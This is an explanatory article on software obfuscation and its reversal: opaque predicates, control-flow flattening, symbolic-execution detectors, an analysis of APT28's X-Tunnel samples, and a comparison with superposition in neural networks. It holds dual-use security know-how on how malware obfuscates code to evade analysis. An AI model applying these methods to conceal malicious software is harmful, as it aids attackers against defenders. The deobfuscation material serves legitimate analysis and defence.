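# Deobfuscating protected software, and whether superposition in neural networks acts as obfuscation

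## Obfuscated programs and unreadable networks: the background

Software obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Deobfuscation turns the obfuscated program into a simpler one with the same behaviour. Both belong to reverse engineering, the practice of working out how a finished artefact functions without access to its design. Companies obfuscate their products to hinder copying, and criminals obfuscate malicious software to escape detection.

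Neural networks are also hard to read, although nobody set out to protect them. A network's behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, and no programmer chose them to be readable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover from these numbers the procedure that a network carries out, and some have compared this work to reverse engineering software. One of their main obstacles is superposition, in which a network layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, which causes interference between the features.

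### From source code to machine code and back

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C. A processor executes only machine code, a sequence of numbers that encode very small steps, such as adding two values, copying a value into memory, or jumping to another instruction. A compiler translates source code into machine code. According to *Options Controlling the Kind of Output*, a manual page for the widely used compiler GCC, this takes up to four stages, always in the same order. Preprocessing pulls in shared files and expands abbreviations. Compilation proper produces assembly language, a human-readable notation for machine instructions. Assembly turns that notation into object files of machine code, and linking joins the object files into one executable file, called the binary.

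Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues use a short C function in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) that is small enough to follow by hand:

```c
void foobar(int a, int b) {
    int x = 1, y = 0;
    if (a != 0) {
        y = 3 + x;
        if (b == 0)
            x = 2 * (a + b);
    }
    assert(x - y != 0);
}
```

The function takes two whole numbers, a and b. Its last instruction, the assertion, halts the program with an error if x and y are equal.

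Compilation removes much of what makes such code legible. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* that variable and function names, comments and most information about data types disappear, loops and conditions become jumps, and a data structure may appear only as a calculation of memory offsets. Optimisation makes the code even harder to read, because the compiler copies, merges and reorders instructions to make the program faster. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SoK* that different source programs can compile to the same machine code, so no tool can determine with certainty which of them the programmer wrote.

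A disassembler performs the first step back, translating machine code into assembly language. Each line of its output holds a memory address, an instruction and the values or locations it operates on. Disassemblers use two main methods. A linear sweep decodes every byte of the executable region in order, including any data stored there. Recursive traversal starts at the program's entry point and follows the jumps, but it fails where the program computes a jump's destination while running. According to *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026), this is why perfect disassembly remains out of reach after decades of research.

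A decompiler goes further and reconstructs something close to source code, usually in the style of C. Analysts commonly use IDA Pro with its Hex-Rays decompiler, Binary Ninja, or Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency developed for tasks such as analysing malicious code. These tools mostly preserve what a program does, but Kohli and colleagues describe them as brittle because, on heavily optimised or obfuscated binaries, they may fail or produce a tangle of jumps that is hard to follow. Language models now write more natural-looking source code from the same input, but their code can behave slightly differently from the binary and mislead an analyst who trusts it.

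A control-flow graph sits between assembly and source code, and shows a program's straight-line blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. *Reimagining Disassembly Interfaces with Visualization* (Hye, LeGendre and Isaacs, 2025) defines a basic block as a set of instructions that must execute sequentially, which normally means that a jump can only come at the end. The function foobar has four such blocks, not counting the assertion's error exit. The first sets x and y and tests a. If a is zero, execution jumps straight to the fourth block, which contains the assertion. Otherwise it enters the second block, which sets y to 4 and tests b, and then either runs the third block, which changes x, or skips it. An analyst can see the graph's three routes from top to bottom at a glance, even without variable names.

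### What an obfuscator must keep and what it tries to destroy

*A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), by Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low, gives the standard definition of an obfuscating transformation. Such a transformation turns a program P into a program P′ with the same observable behaviour. If P terminates normally, P′ must also terminate and produce the same output. If P crashes or never finishes, P′ may do anything. Observable behaviour means what the user experiences, so P′ may be slower or use more memory than P, and may even create files that P does not, provided the user does not notice them.

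Within these limits the obfuscator tries to make the program as confusing as it can, and Collberg and colleagues call its success in doing so potency. They take some measure of complexity E, such as the number of branch conditions or the depth to which loops are nested, and define the potency of a transformation on P as

E(P′) / E(P) − 1.

A transformation with a potency above zero has made the program more complex. If E counts "if" conditions, foobar scores 2, and a version with six more has a potency of 8/2 − 1 = 3. The weakness of this measure is that anyone can add conditions that a reader recognises as useless. Its inventors saw this at once and added a second criterion, resilience, which covers how much effort it takes to write an automatic deobfuscator and how much time and memory that deobfuscator needs. A further criterion, cost, is the slowdown and extra memory that the protection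 imposes. Stealth, which is how well the added code blends in with the original, followed in 1998.

Bjorn De Sutter, who studies software protection at Ghent University, finds these criteria unsatisfactory. In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025), he doubts that complexity measures devised for ordinary software capture how hard obfuscated code is for a person to follow. He also objects that resilience concerns only undoing an obfuscation, whereas in practice analysts rarely undo one completely and instead work around it. For example, someone who wants a secret key can often copy it from memory when the program uses it, with little need to understand the confusing code around it.

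Four rewriting techniques matter most for what follows:

- An opaque predicate is a branch condition that always has the same value, built so that this is hard to see.
- Control-flow flattening routes every block through one central dispatcher, and the original order disappears from the graph.
- Mixed Boolean-arithmetic disguises a simple calculation as an expression that mixes bitwise and arithmetic operations.
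- Virtualization-based obfuscation translates code into bytecode for a custom interpreter, which the author ships with the program.

All four occur in real attacks. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017, last updated May 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, links opaque predicates to the hacking group Mustang Panda and flattening to the malware LODEINFO. It also records that the malware ANELLDR combines flattening with mixed Boolean-arithmetic, and that the group APT41 used files protected with VMProtect, a commercial virtualizer, in several intrusions.

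### Who obfuscates, and why

Collberg and colleagues explain the commercial motive for obfuscation with two rival developers. Alice sells a program, and Bob wants its best algorithm. Copyright law forbids him to resell her program, but he could copy the algorithm into his own product, which would be hard for her to detect and expensive to pursue. Alice's safest option is to keep the program on her own server, but that makes it slower for users. Otherwise, she can obfuscate it before distributing it. Bob only needs a version that he and his programmers can understand, not her original source code.

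Vendors also protect software to safeguard cryptographic keys, enforce copy protection and prevent cheating in multiplayer games, according to *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023). Niroshan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise obfuscated Android apps and ran them on more than 500,000 apps from Google's store. They report in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (2025) that developers had obfuscated over 90 per cent of the top 1,000. This doesn't mean the obfuscation is strong, since ProGuard, one of the two most popular tools, only renames identifiers and optimises the code.

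The Brain virus of 1986, probably the first for MS-DOS, hid its code by intercepting attempts to read it and returning something harmless instead. *Protecting Software through Obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser et al., 2016) reports that almost all newly discovered malware used some form of obfuscation. Malware authors no longer need to know how to obfuscate code themselves, because services such as HeartCrypt and BatCloak obfuscate a customer's program on demand through a web page, according to *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025).

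Obfuscation does not provide lasting secrecy in any of these cases. The person who runs the program controls the machine, can stop it at any instruction and can inspect its memory, and De Sutter and colleagues conclude that with enough time and resources such an attacker always succeeds. Barak and others also proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can be secure, in the cryptographer's sense, for every program. Protection only delays attackers. A vendor wants the attack to cost more than it yields, while a malware author wants to stay undetected until the program has earned enough money or done enough damage.

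### How analysts take a program apart

Schrittwieser and colleagues distinguish four aims an analyst may have: finding a piece of data in the program, finding where it performs some function, extracting a fragment for reuse, and understanding the program. Understanding is the most demanding. For example, an analyst can steal the key from a program that decrypts films by locating about sixteen bytes, but has to know how its cipher works to judge whether the cipher is any good.

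The methods fall into two families. Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example by drawing the control-flow graph of foobar. It can cover all the code, but it has trouble with anything the program decides only at run time. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens, for example by calling foobar with a = 1 and b = 1 and noting that x ends as 1 and y as 4. Its observations are exact but apply only to the runs that took place.

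A dynamic analysis usually records an execution trace, the list of instructions and values from one run. For foobar with a = 1 and b = 1, the trace is: set x to 1 and y to 0; a is not zero; set y to 4; b is not zero; x − y is −3, so the assertion holds. The line that changes x does not appear, so this trace cannot show what happens when b is zero.

Symbolic execution removes that restriction by running code on symbols instead of numbers, to obtain formulas for its results. Let the inputs of foobar be α and β. At each condition the analysis splits in two and notes what must hold on either side. If α = 0, then x − y = 1 and the assertion holds. If α ≠ 0 and β ≠ 0, then x − y = −3 and it holds again. On the remaining route, x is 2(α + β) and y is 4, so the program fails exactly when

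2(α + β) − 4 = 0, α ≠ 0 and β = 0.

The formula above is then passed to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical or arithmetic formula can be satisfied. The theories are sets of rules, such as those of integer arithmetic. The solver returns α = 2 and β = 0, an input that crashes foobar. Each of the two inputs can take 2³² values, so random testing would have to search about 18 quintillion pairs.

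Protectors exploit two limits of symbolic execution: loops can make the number of paths grow exponentially, and solvers do badly on some arithmetic, especially multiplication of variables. Analysts therefore often run the program on concrete inputs and compute formulas only along the path it takes. In *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code*, Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues treat deobfuscation as simplification that preserves behaviour, without assuming which technique the protector used.

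### Weights, activations, neurons and features

A neural network is also a program in the sense that it turns inputs into outputs by a fixed sequence of operations. Most of these operations are multiplications and additions, arranged in layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. With that function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 turns the input (3, 1) into 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. For the input (0, 1), the sum is −2, so the output is 0.

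A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input, and it changes with every input. The weights and constants, together called parameters, stay fixed once training is over. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the network's outputs on example data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanism it produces. They describe a small network that learned a form of addition in which the numbers wrap round, as on a clock face. It used Fourier transforms, a method that few people would choose and that researchers recognised only afterwards.

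A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent "this word is plural" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). When this feature is active with strength 5, the activation is (3, 4). Multiplying the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding the results recovers the strength: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If a second feature, "this word is French", lies along (1, 0) and is also active with strength 2, the activation becomes (5, 4) and the reading for "plural" rises to 6.2. The extra 1.2 is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features that share its dimensions.

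The same numbers give an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features. The first neuron has the value 5, of which 3 comes from "plural" and 2 from "French", but the value alone doesn't reveal this split. Two features could have avoided the problem by having perpendicular directions, but a third could not, because a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions. Researchers have used very small networks, built for the purpose, to study why networks nevertheless represent more features than they have dimensions.

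### Olah's comparison

In June 2022 Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, published *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note that compares reverse engineering software with reverse engineering neural networks. He calls the analogy "quite a deep" one and lays it out as follows.

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
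|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation, activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A neural network's architecture, the fixed arrangement of its layers and operations, corresponds to a machine that can run many programs. The parameters are like the program loaded into it, since they determine how earlier activations affect later ones. Activations are like the program's memory, which also changes from input to input.

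Olah uses the analogy to argue that understanding a neural network is feasible. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with their dimension, so no one can understand it by going through them all. The same is true of ordinary software, but a reader can understand foobar without checking its 18 quintillion input pairs, because its code is a short description of what happens to all of them. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one. Olah adds that people do come to understand compiled operating systems, and that nobody should expect networks to be easier.

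Olah regards dividing activations into independently understandable parts as the central task. The statement y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has no variable names, and must first divide memory into pieces that make sense separately and then work out what each one means. Olah remarks that a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but that one whose memory had no coherent variables "seems terrifying". Similarly, a network parameter connects two activations and means nothing until one knows what they represent.

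In most software, a byte in memory usually represents one thing, partly because programmers find this convenient and partly because processors operate on whole bytes. Olah sees a similar pressure in neural networks, where applying a simple function to each neuron separately often encourages features to line up with single neurons. When they do, each neuron can be read like a variable. Polysemantic neurons are harder to read because they respond to several unrelated features. Olah thinks they make a network much harder to reverse engineer, but not impossible, and he compares the difficulty to that of programs with "strange memory layouts".

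The note contains no experiment and doesn't discuss obfuscation, but a software protector might also create an odd memory layout on purpose. The note also leaves unclear what a network's variables are. Olah rejects defining a feature as any function of the input, because a "car and cat detector" would then count as much as a car detector. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, and suggests that they may be whatever a network would dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. An analyst of protected software has a clearer target, because there was an original program P, and the recovered version either behaves like it or does not.

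This comparison raises two questions. First, does superposition behave like obfuscation, so that a superposed network relates to some simpler network as P′ relates to P? Second, do the tactics that analysts use on protected programs, such as tracing them, simplifying them and working around the protection, also work on networks that nobody meant to protect?

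## Opaque predicates: false branches in the X-Tunnel malware

*Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1998) calls a branch condition, or predicate, opaque if the obfuscator knows its outcome in advance but a deobfuscator has difficulty deducing it. If the condition is always true, the code on its false side never runs, so the obfuscator can put anything there, such as a copy of the real code with a bug in it. The paper also allows two-way conditions, which may come out either way. In that case the obfuscator puts a copy of the same block on each side and disguises each copy differently, so the reader has to work out that they do the same thing.

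It is hard to make an opaque predicate both resilient and stealthy. A test of whether a 512-bit number is prime, for example, resists automatic analysis, but a human reader would notice it at once in most programs.

Ming, Xu and colleagues, in *LOOP* (2015), sort opaque predicates by what fixes their value:

- An invariant predicate is fixed by arithmetic alone. For example, x³ − x is divisible by 3 for every whole number x.
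- A contextual predicate depends on something that the program has already established. The condition x² − 4x + 3 > 0 is false for x = 2 but true whenever x > 3, so an obfuscator can place it behind a test for x > 3.
- Dynamic predicates come in groups that agree with one another within a run but may all change in the next.

Dynamic predicates fit the definition only loosely, because their values can vary as long as they always agree with each other. Suppose a program has to execute three instructions in order. If condition p is true, it executes the first instruction; otherwise, it executes the first two. A second condition q, which always agrees with p, then selects a block containing the remaining two instructions or the remaining one. Every run executes the same three instructions, but the control-flow graph shows four paths.

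### Why 7y² − 1 is never a square

Collberg and colleagues used the condition 7y² − 1 ≠ x² as an example in 1998, and it turned up 17 years later in the X-Tunnel malware. It is true for all whole numbers x and y, which we can prove using remainders on division by 8. The square of a whole number can only leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 4. When y² leaves 0, 1 or 4, 7y² − 1 leaves 7, 6 or 3 respectively. None of these is a remainder that x² can have, so the two sides are never equal.

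A 32-bit register keeps only the remainder on division by 2³², so larger results wrap round. Since 2³² is a multiple of 8, wrapping doesn't change the remainder on division by 8, and the argument still holds. Wrapping can break other identities. For example, x³ − x is divisible by 3 for every whole number x, but when x = 2000 its value is 7,999,998,000, which wraps to 3,705,030,704, and this is not divisible by 3. An obfuscator that used this condition without restricting x would break the program.

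David, Bardin and Marion (2016), in *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes*, show the machine instructions that Obfuscator-LLVM, an open-source obfuscator, produces for the condition. In slightly simplified form they are:

```asm
mov  eax, x       ; eax = x
mov  ecx, y       ; ecx = y
imul ecx, ecx     ; ecx = y*y
imul ecx, 7       ; ecx = 7*y*y
sub  ecx, 1       ; ecx = 7*y*y - 1
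imul eax, eax     ; eax = x*x
cmp  ecx, eax     ; compare them
jz   junk         ; jump if equal, which never happens
```

### What a false branch does to the listing

In Obfuscator-LLVM, this technique is called bogus control flow. The code at "junk" is dead code, which makes the program larger without affecting its output, much as a neuron that outputs zero for every input adds parameters to a network. A recursive disassembler can't detect that the jump never happens, so it follows both branches and adds the junk to the control-flow graph.

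*A Heuristic Approach to Detect Opaque Predicates that Disrupt Static Disassembly* (Tung and Harris, 2020) focuses on dead branches that contain junk bytes instead of instructions. x86 instructions vary in length, and a disassembler that starts at the wrong byte often still produces a valid but meaningless listing. The junk can therefore corrupt the listing of real code nearby, even though the running program never executes the junk.

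David and colleagues measured the effect on five small programs. One, an implementation of bubble sort, had 121 instructions before obfuscation. Afterwards it had 1,026 that could run, many of which only computed opaque predicates. The disassembler IDA listed 1,531, so about a third of the instructions an analyst would have had to read were dead code.

### Asking a solver about the last few instructions

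Running a program proves that the branches it takes are possible, but no number of runs can prove that a branch is impossible. Collberg and colleagues suggested examining any condition whose result never changes over many test runs, but a check for a rare error can also give the same result every time.

Symbolic execution can prove that a branch is impossible, but when it follows the whole path from the start of the program, it often flags branches that are impossible only at that point in the run. In the third round of a loop that repeats ten times, for example, the path so far fixes the counter at 3, so the program can't leave the loop. Whole-path analysis would report the exit as impossible, although the program uses it seven rounds later. David and colleagues tested whole-path analysis on a trace of 115,000 instructions. It took 17 hours and 43 minutes, classified 7,749 untaken branches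 as impossible and ran out of time on another 2,460. Their method, which looked back at most 20 instructions, took about four minutes and classified 54 as impossible.

They call it backward-bounded dynamic symbolic execution. It works as follows:

1. Run the program and record a trace. If a conditional jump goes both ways in the trace, it is genuine.
2. If it goes only one way, step back k instructions along the trace and keep those that affect the condition.
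3. Treat every value that these instructions use but do not set as an unknown that could be anything.
4. Ask an SMT solver whether some choice of the unknowns would send the jump the other way. If none exists, label the predicate opaque. If one exists, or the solver runs out of time, treat the predicate as genuine.

In the listing above, the solver needs only the five instructions before the jump, which square both registers, multiply y² by 7, subtract 1 and compare the result with x². It finds no 32-bit values that satisfy 7y² − 1 = x², so it doesn't matter where x and y came from. A short window is enough for invariant predicates because the contradiction is in the formula itself.

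The method misses an opaque predicate if the window is too short. With k = 3, the window holds only the subtraction, the squaring of eax and the comparison. The value of ecx before the subtraction is then an unknown w. The solver can satisfy w − 1 = x² with w = 5 and x = 2, so the method wrongly classifies the predicate as genuine.

The opposite error, labeling a real branch opaque, occurs because the trace doesn't contain every route to the branch. For example, a run of the function foobar with a = 1 and b = 1 reaches the assertion with x = 1 and y = 4. If the window extends back to where the program set these values, the solver finds that x − y can't be zero, and the analysis labels the assertion opaque. But with a = 2 and b = 0, execution goes through a block that isn't in the trace, and the assertion fails. A longer window includes more facts specific to one run, so it produces more of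 these errors.

David and colleagues looked for a good value of k by testing 5,556 opaque and 5,183 genuine conditions. The conditions came from 100 ordinary Unix tools and 20 obfuscated versions of each of five small programs.

| k | Opaque predicates missed | Genuine conditions labelled opaque | Average solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,653 | 30 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 995 | 196 | 0.011 |
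| 12 | 11 | 293 | 0.014 |
| 16 | 0 | 372 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0 | 468 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 12 | 725 | 0.189 |

The recommended k for invariant predicates is between 10 and 20. The method starts to miss predicates again at k = 32, where it misses 4, because the longer formulas make the solver run out of time.

However, the best bound depends on the obfuscator. In *DBB-DSE*, Yang, Choi and Cho (2020) needed a bound of 39 instructions for a set of programs that included malware protected with Code Virtualizer, a commercial virtualizer. A bound of 15 was enough when they counted only distinct instructions that feed data into the condition. This improved accuracy only slightly (120 predicates found instead of 119, with no false alarms either way), but the new bound should need less adjustment from one obfuscator to the next.

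Working from a trace also keeps the method from misclassifying some conditions that only look opaque. David and colleagues found one in ASPack, a tool that compresses programs and unpacks them at run time. The condition looks opaque because an instruction just before it sets the tested value to 0. The program later overwrites that instruction in memory so that it sets the value to 1, and the branch then goes the other way, so a static analysis would have deleted live code.

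### The X-Tunnel samples

X-Tunnel relays encrypted traffic for other malware on machines that can't reach the attackers' server directly. It belongs to APT28, or Fancy Bear, a hacking group with suspected ties to Russian intelligence. David and colleagues had three samples, timestamped June, July and November 2015. The June sample was unprotected and had 231,907 instructions. The other two were obfuscated and about twice as long, and the analysts wanted to know whether the attackers had added new functions.

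The researchers couldn't safely record a trace, since X-Tunnel has to connect to its operators' server and many of its branches depend on network traffic. But it didn't modify its own code, so a disassembler could list all of it. They worked statically and tested both sides of every conditional jump, with k = 16 and a limit of six seconds per query. For each predicate they identified as opaque, they then reconstructed its formula and marked the instructions that served only to compute it, which the paper calls spurious.

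| | July sample | November sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional jumps tested | 34,505 | 30,147 |
| Opaque predicates found | 11,973 | 9,790 |
| Opaque predicates missed | 1,046 | 914 |
| Genuine conditions labelled opaque | 2,968 | 2,543 |
| Dead instructions | 24% | 26% |
| Spurious instructions | 20% | 18% |
| Longest dependency chain (instructions) | 230 | 148 |
| Running time | 1 h 46 min | 1 h 31 min |

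All the opaque predicates came from two formulas, 7y² − 1 ≠ x² and 2/(x² + 1) ≠ y² + 3. In whole-number division, the left side of the second formula can only be 0, 1 or 2, while the right side is at least 3. The two sides stay unequal even if y² + 3 wraps around, because it always leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 7 when divided by 8.

David and colleagues checked their results by comparing each reconstructed formula with the two the obfuscator was known to use. They report that false alarms made up 8.4 to 8.6 per cent of all the jumps tested. But about a fifth of the predicates labelled opaque were false alarms, so an analyst who deleted every flagged branch would have removed a good deal of working code. Comparing formulas can catch these errors, but only because the obfuscator used so few formulas.

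A dependency chain is the distance between a predicate and the instructions that set its variables. The average chain was 8.7 instructions long, but one reached 230 because X-Tunnel sometimes computes intermediate results at the start of a function and uses them much later. A window of 16 instructions still caught all but about 8 per cent of the opaque predicates, because the solver needs only enough of the calculation to reach a contradiction.

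Removing the dead and spurious instructions left 279,483 instructions in the July sample and 241,177 in the November sample. The November count is only 9,270 higher than that of the unprotected June sample. David and colleagues think that most of the extra instructions are obfuscation they missed. They did not go on to compare the cleaned programs with the June sample, so their paper leaves open whether the attackers had added anything.

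The site shell-storm published a separate extraction from the November sample, made with the symbolic execution tool Triton. It contained fewer opaque predicates (7,209), but the same two formulas accounted for 98 per cent of them. Most of the rest had the form x − x = 0.

### Harder predicates and other detectors

X-Tunnel's protection was weak because it used formulas that solvers handle easily. Ming and colleagues timed the solver STP on ten common invariant predicates, and it proved 7y² − 1 ≠ x² in 0.008 seconds. It needed 22.7 seconds to prove that x² + x + 7 is never divisible by 81. A proof that slow would exceed David and colleagues' time limit, so their method would treat the predicate as genuine. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic and cryptographic hash functions can make the formulas even harder to solve.

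David and colleagues say they have no direct remedy for this, but that a timeout is a clue, because short windows rarely cause one. None of the 10,739 queries timed out in their test with k = 16. An analyst can examine the few branches that do time out, work out the pattern by hand and then search for it in the rest of the program. Unusual arithmetic also makes malware easier for a scanner to recognise.

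Obfuscators can also attack the path analysis. One scheme inserts a useless loop that takes an input value and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. According to the 3x + 1 conjecture, it always does. The number of rounds varies with the input, so symbolic execution has a new path to analyze for each number of rounds. Ming and colleagues could not detect such loops with their tool. They suggest running the program on many inputs and checking whether the loop always ends on the same value.

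Collberg and colleagues recommended predicates built from pointers, variables that hold memory addresses. The obfuscated program builds two separate networks of linked objects and keeps moving one pointer around in each. The two pointers can never be equal, but proving this means tracking every change to the networks, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, criticise earlier designs for appealing only loosely to the difficulty of such problems. They generate predicates from instances of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Cao, Zhou and Zhuang (2025) propose new opaque predicates to resist dynamic symbolic execution, because they consider traditional ones increasingly vulnerable to it.

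Machine learning can detect opaque predicates without a solver. In *Defeating Opaque Predicates Statically through Machine Learning and Binary Analysis*, Tofighi-Shirazi and Elbaz-Vincent (2019) execute each function symbolically up to a predicate and write out the resulting formulas as text. They replace specific names and numbers with neutral symbols and count how often each term occurs. A decision tree, which classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, uses these counts to predict whether the predicate is opaque. A second tree predicts whether an opaque predicate is always true or always false.

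The first tree was right 89 per cent of the time on programs obfuscated with Obfuscator-LLVM alone, and 93 to 99 per cent of the time on programs obfuscated with the research obfuscator Tigress. The trees' advantage over solvers appears on difficult predicates. When Tigress combined mixed Boolean-arithmetic with pointer structures, the trees removed 85 per cent of the opaque predicates, compared with 52 per cent for dynamic symbolic execution.

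The trees, however, learn what an obfuscator's output looks like without proving anything about the condition. Their accuracy rose when Tigress applied further transformations, because these made the patterns more distinctive. A tree trained on one obfuscator's output did poorly on output from another that builds its predicates differently, and the method fails if a virtualizer later turns the predicates into bytecode.

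Language models can explain why a condition is opaque, but their explanations are sometimes wrong. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) describes a test on assembly code with bogus control flow in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on the first attempt. ChatGPT-4o misread a condition that tests whether v(v − 1) is even, and so reconstructed the wrong control flow. That condition is always true, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) reports that a few hints about common predicate patterns clearly improved the results. As the number of opaque branches grew, DeepSeek-V2 and the Qwen models invented code more often and sometimes left out important parts of the program, even where they preserved its main control flow. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and an analyst can check any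 answer by giving the condition to a solver.

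## Control-flow flattening: a sorting routine and its recovery

Control-flow flattening hides a program's real branches, whereas opaque predicates add false ones and leave the real ones in place. The obfuscator cuts a function into its basic blocks, numbers them and puts them side by side inside a loop. A state variable holds the number of the block to run next. At the top of the loop, a dispatcher reads this variable and jumps to the matching block, which runs, updates the state variable and returns to the dispatcher. *Flatten*, a page in the manual for the Tigress obfuscator, credits the algorithm to Chenxi Wang.

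### Flattening a bubble sort by hand

Bubble sort orders a list of numbers by comparing neighbours and swapping every pair that is out of order. Each pass moves the largest remaining number to the end. The comments show the number of each basic block.

```c
void sort(int a[], int n) {
    int i = 0, j, t;                  // block 1
    while (i < n - 1) {               // block 2
        j = 0;                        // block 3
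        while (j < n - 1 - i) {       // block 4
            if (a[j] > a[j + 1]) {    // block 5
                t = a[j];             // block 6
                a[j] = a[j + 1];
                a[j + 1] = t;
            }
            j = j + 1;                // block 7
        }
        i = i + 1;                    // block 8
    }
}
```

László and Kiss (2009), in *Obfuscating C++ Programs via Control Flow Flattening*, work out what has to happen to each construct of the language. A loop cannot remain a loop, because its test and its body end up in separate blocks. The test becomes a choice between two state values, and the last block of the body sets the state back to the test. The same goes for a statement that breaks out of a loop early, which would otherwise act on the dispatcher's loop. With state 0 for "finished", the sort becomes:

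```c
void sort(int a[], int n) {
    int i, j, t, state = 1;
    while (state != 0) {
        switch (state) {
        case 1: i = 0;      state = 2;                break;
        case 2: state = (i < n - 1) ? 3 : 0;          break;
        case 3: j = 0;      state = 4;                break;
        case 4: state = (j < n - 1 - i) ? 5 : 8;      break;
        case 5: state = (a[j] > a[j + 1]) ? 6 : 7;    break;
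        case 6: t = a[j];   a[j] = a[j + 1];
                a[j + 1] = t;  state = 7;             break;
        case 7: j = j + 1;  state = 4;                break;
        case 8: i = i + 1;  state = 2;                break;
        }
    }
}
```

The control-flow graph of the original has a visible inner loop (4, 5, 6, 7) inside an outer one:

```
        1
        |
        v
  +---> 2 ------> return
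  |     |
  |     v
  |     3
  |     |
  |     v
  8 <-- 4 <-----+
        |       |
        v       |
        5 ----> 7
        |       ^
        v       |
        6 ------+
```

After flattening, every block has the same neighbours:

```
          state = 1
              |
              v
  +-----> dispatcher -----> return
  |           |
  |  +--+--+--+--+--+--+--+
  |  |  |  |  |  |  |  |  |
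  |  v  v  v  v  v  v  v  v
  |  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
  |  |  |  |  |  |  |  |  |
  +--+--+--+--+--+--+--+--+
```

Flattening raises the sorting routine's cyclomatic complexity, the number of decision points plus one, from 4 to 13. By Collberg and colleagues' definition, that is a potency of 13/4 − 1 = 2.25. László and Kiss flattened 23 functions from benchmark programs and found that cyclomatic complexity grew 3.95-fold on average, while both size and running time roughly doubled. A vendor can limit the increase in size and running time by flattening only the functions that matter.

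### Recovering the order

The program still contains the order of the blocks, because each block has to record which one follows it. This order is harder to see in a real binary than in the listing above. Obfuscator-LLVM, for example, uses random-looking 32-bit numbers as states, and its dispatcher is a long series of comparisons.

The analyst starts with the dispatcher, the place where many blocks jump back and the program compares one variable, the state, with many constants. According to Batteux's *D810* (2021), the reverse engineer Rolf Rolles used the randomness of these constants as a sign of flattening.

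The next step is to separate the original blocks from those that only route execution. Quarkslab's *Deobfuscation recovering an OLLVM protected program* does this by each block's position in the control-flow graph. In code from Obfuscator-LLVM, the original blocks jump to one collecting block, the pre-dispatcher, which leads back to the dispatcher. So the analyst lists every block that jumps to the pre-dispatcher, adds the function's entry and its return block, which has no successor, and treats the rest as routing.

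Then the analyst needs the next state that each original block sets. Running the program gives part of the answer. For the list (5, 3), the sort passes through the states 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 4, 8, 2 and 0, which reveals ten of the eleven connections in the original graph. The missing one, from 5 to 7, occurs only when two neighbours are already in order. Symbolic execution of one block at a time finds both outcomes. In machine code, block 5 might look like this:

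```asm
mov   eax, 0x3F21A9C4   ; state of block 7
mov   ecx, 0x9B07D512   ; state of block 6
cmp   edx, esi          ; compare a[j] with a[j+1]
cmovg eax, ecx          ; if a[j] is larger, take block 6
mov   [state], eax
jmp   dispatcher
```

The fourth instruction is a conditional move, which copies a value only if the comparison came out a certain way. With unknown list entries, the symbolic result is not a number but a formula: 0x9B07D512 if a[j] > a[j+1], otherwise 0x3F21A9C4. Quarkslab's script carries on through the dispatcher with each value until it reaches another original block. For the whole sort the results are:

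| Block | Work | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | set i to 0 | 2 |
| 2 | compare i with n − 1 | 3 or 0 |
| 3 | set j to 0 | 4 |
| 4 | compare j with n − 1 − i | 5 or 8 |
| 5 | compare two neighbours | 6 or 7 |
| 6 | swap them | 7 |
| 7 | add 1 to j | 4 |
| 8 | add 1 to i | 2 |

Each row gives one or two arrows. The analyst replaces the jump to the dispatcher with a direct jump to the next block, or with a conditional jump if the row gives two arrows. Nothing then reads the state variable, so the analyst can remove the dispatcher and the assignments to the state as dead code. This leaves the first graph. A decompiler can now recognise the loops from the arrows that lead back from 7 to 4 and from 8 to 2.

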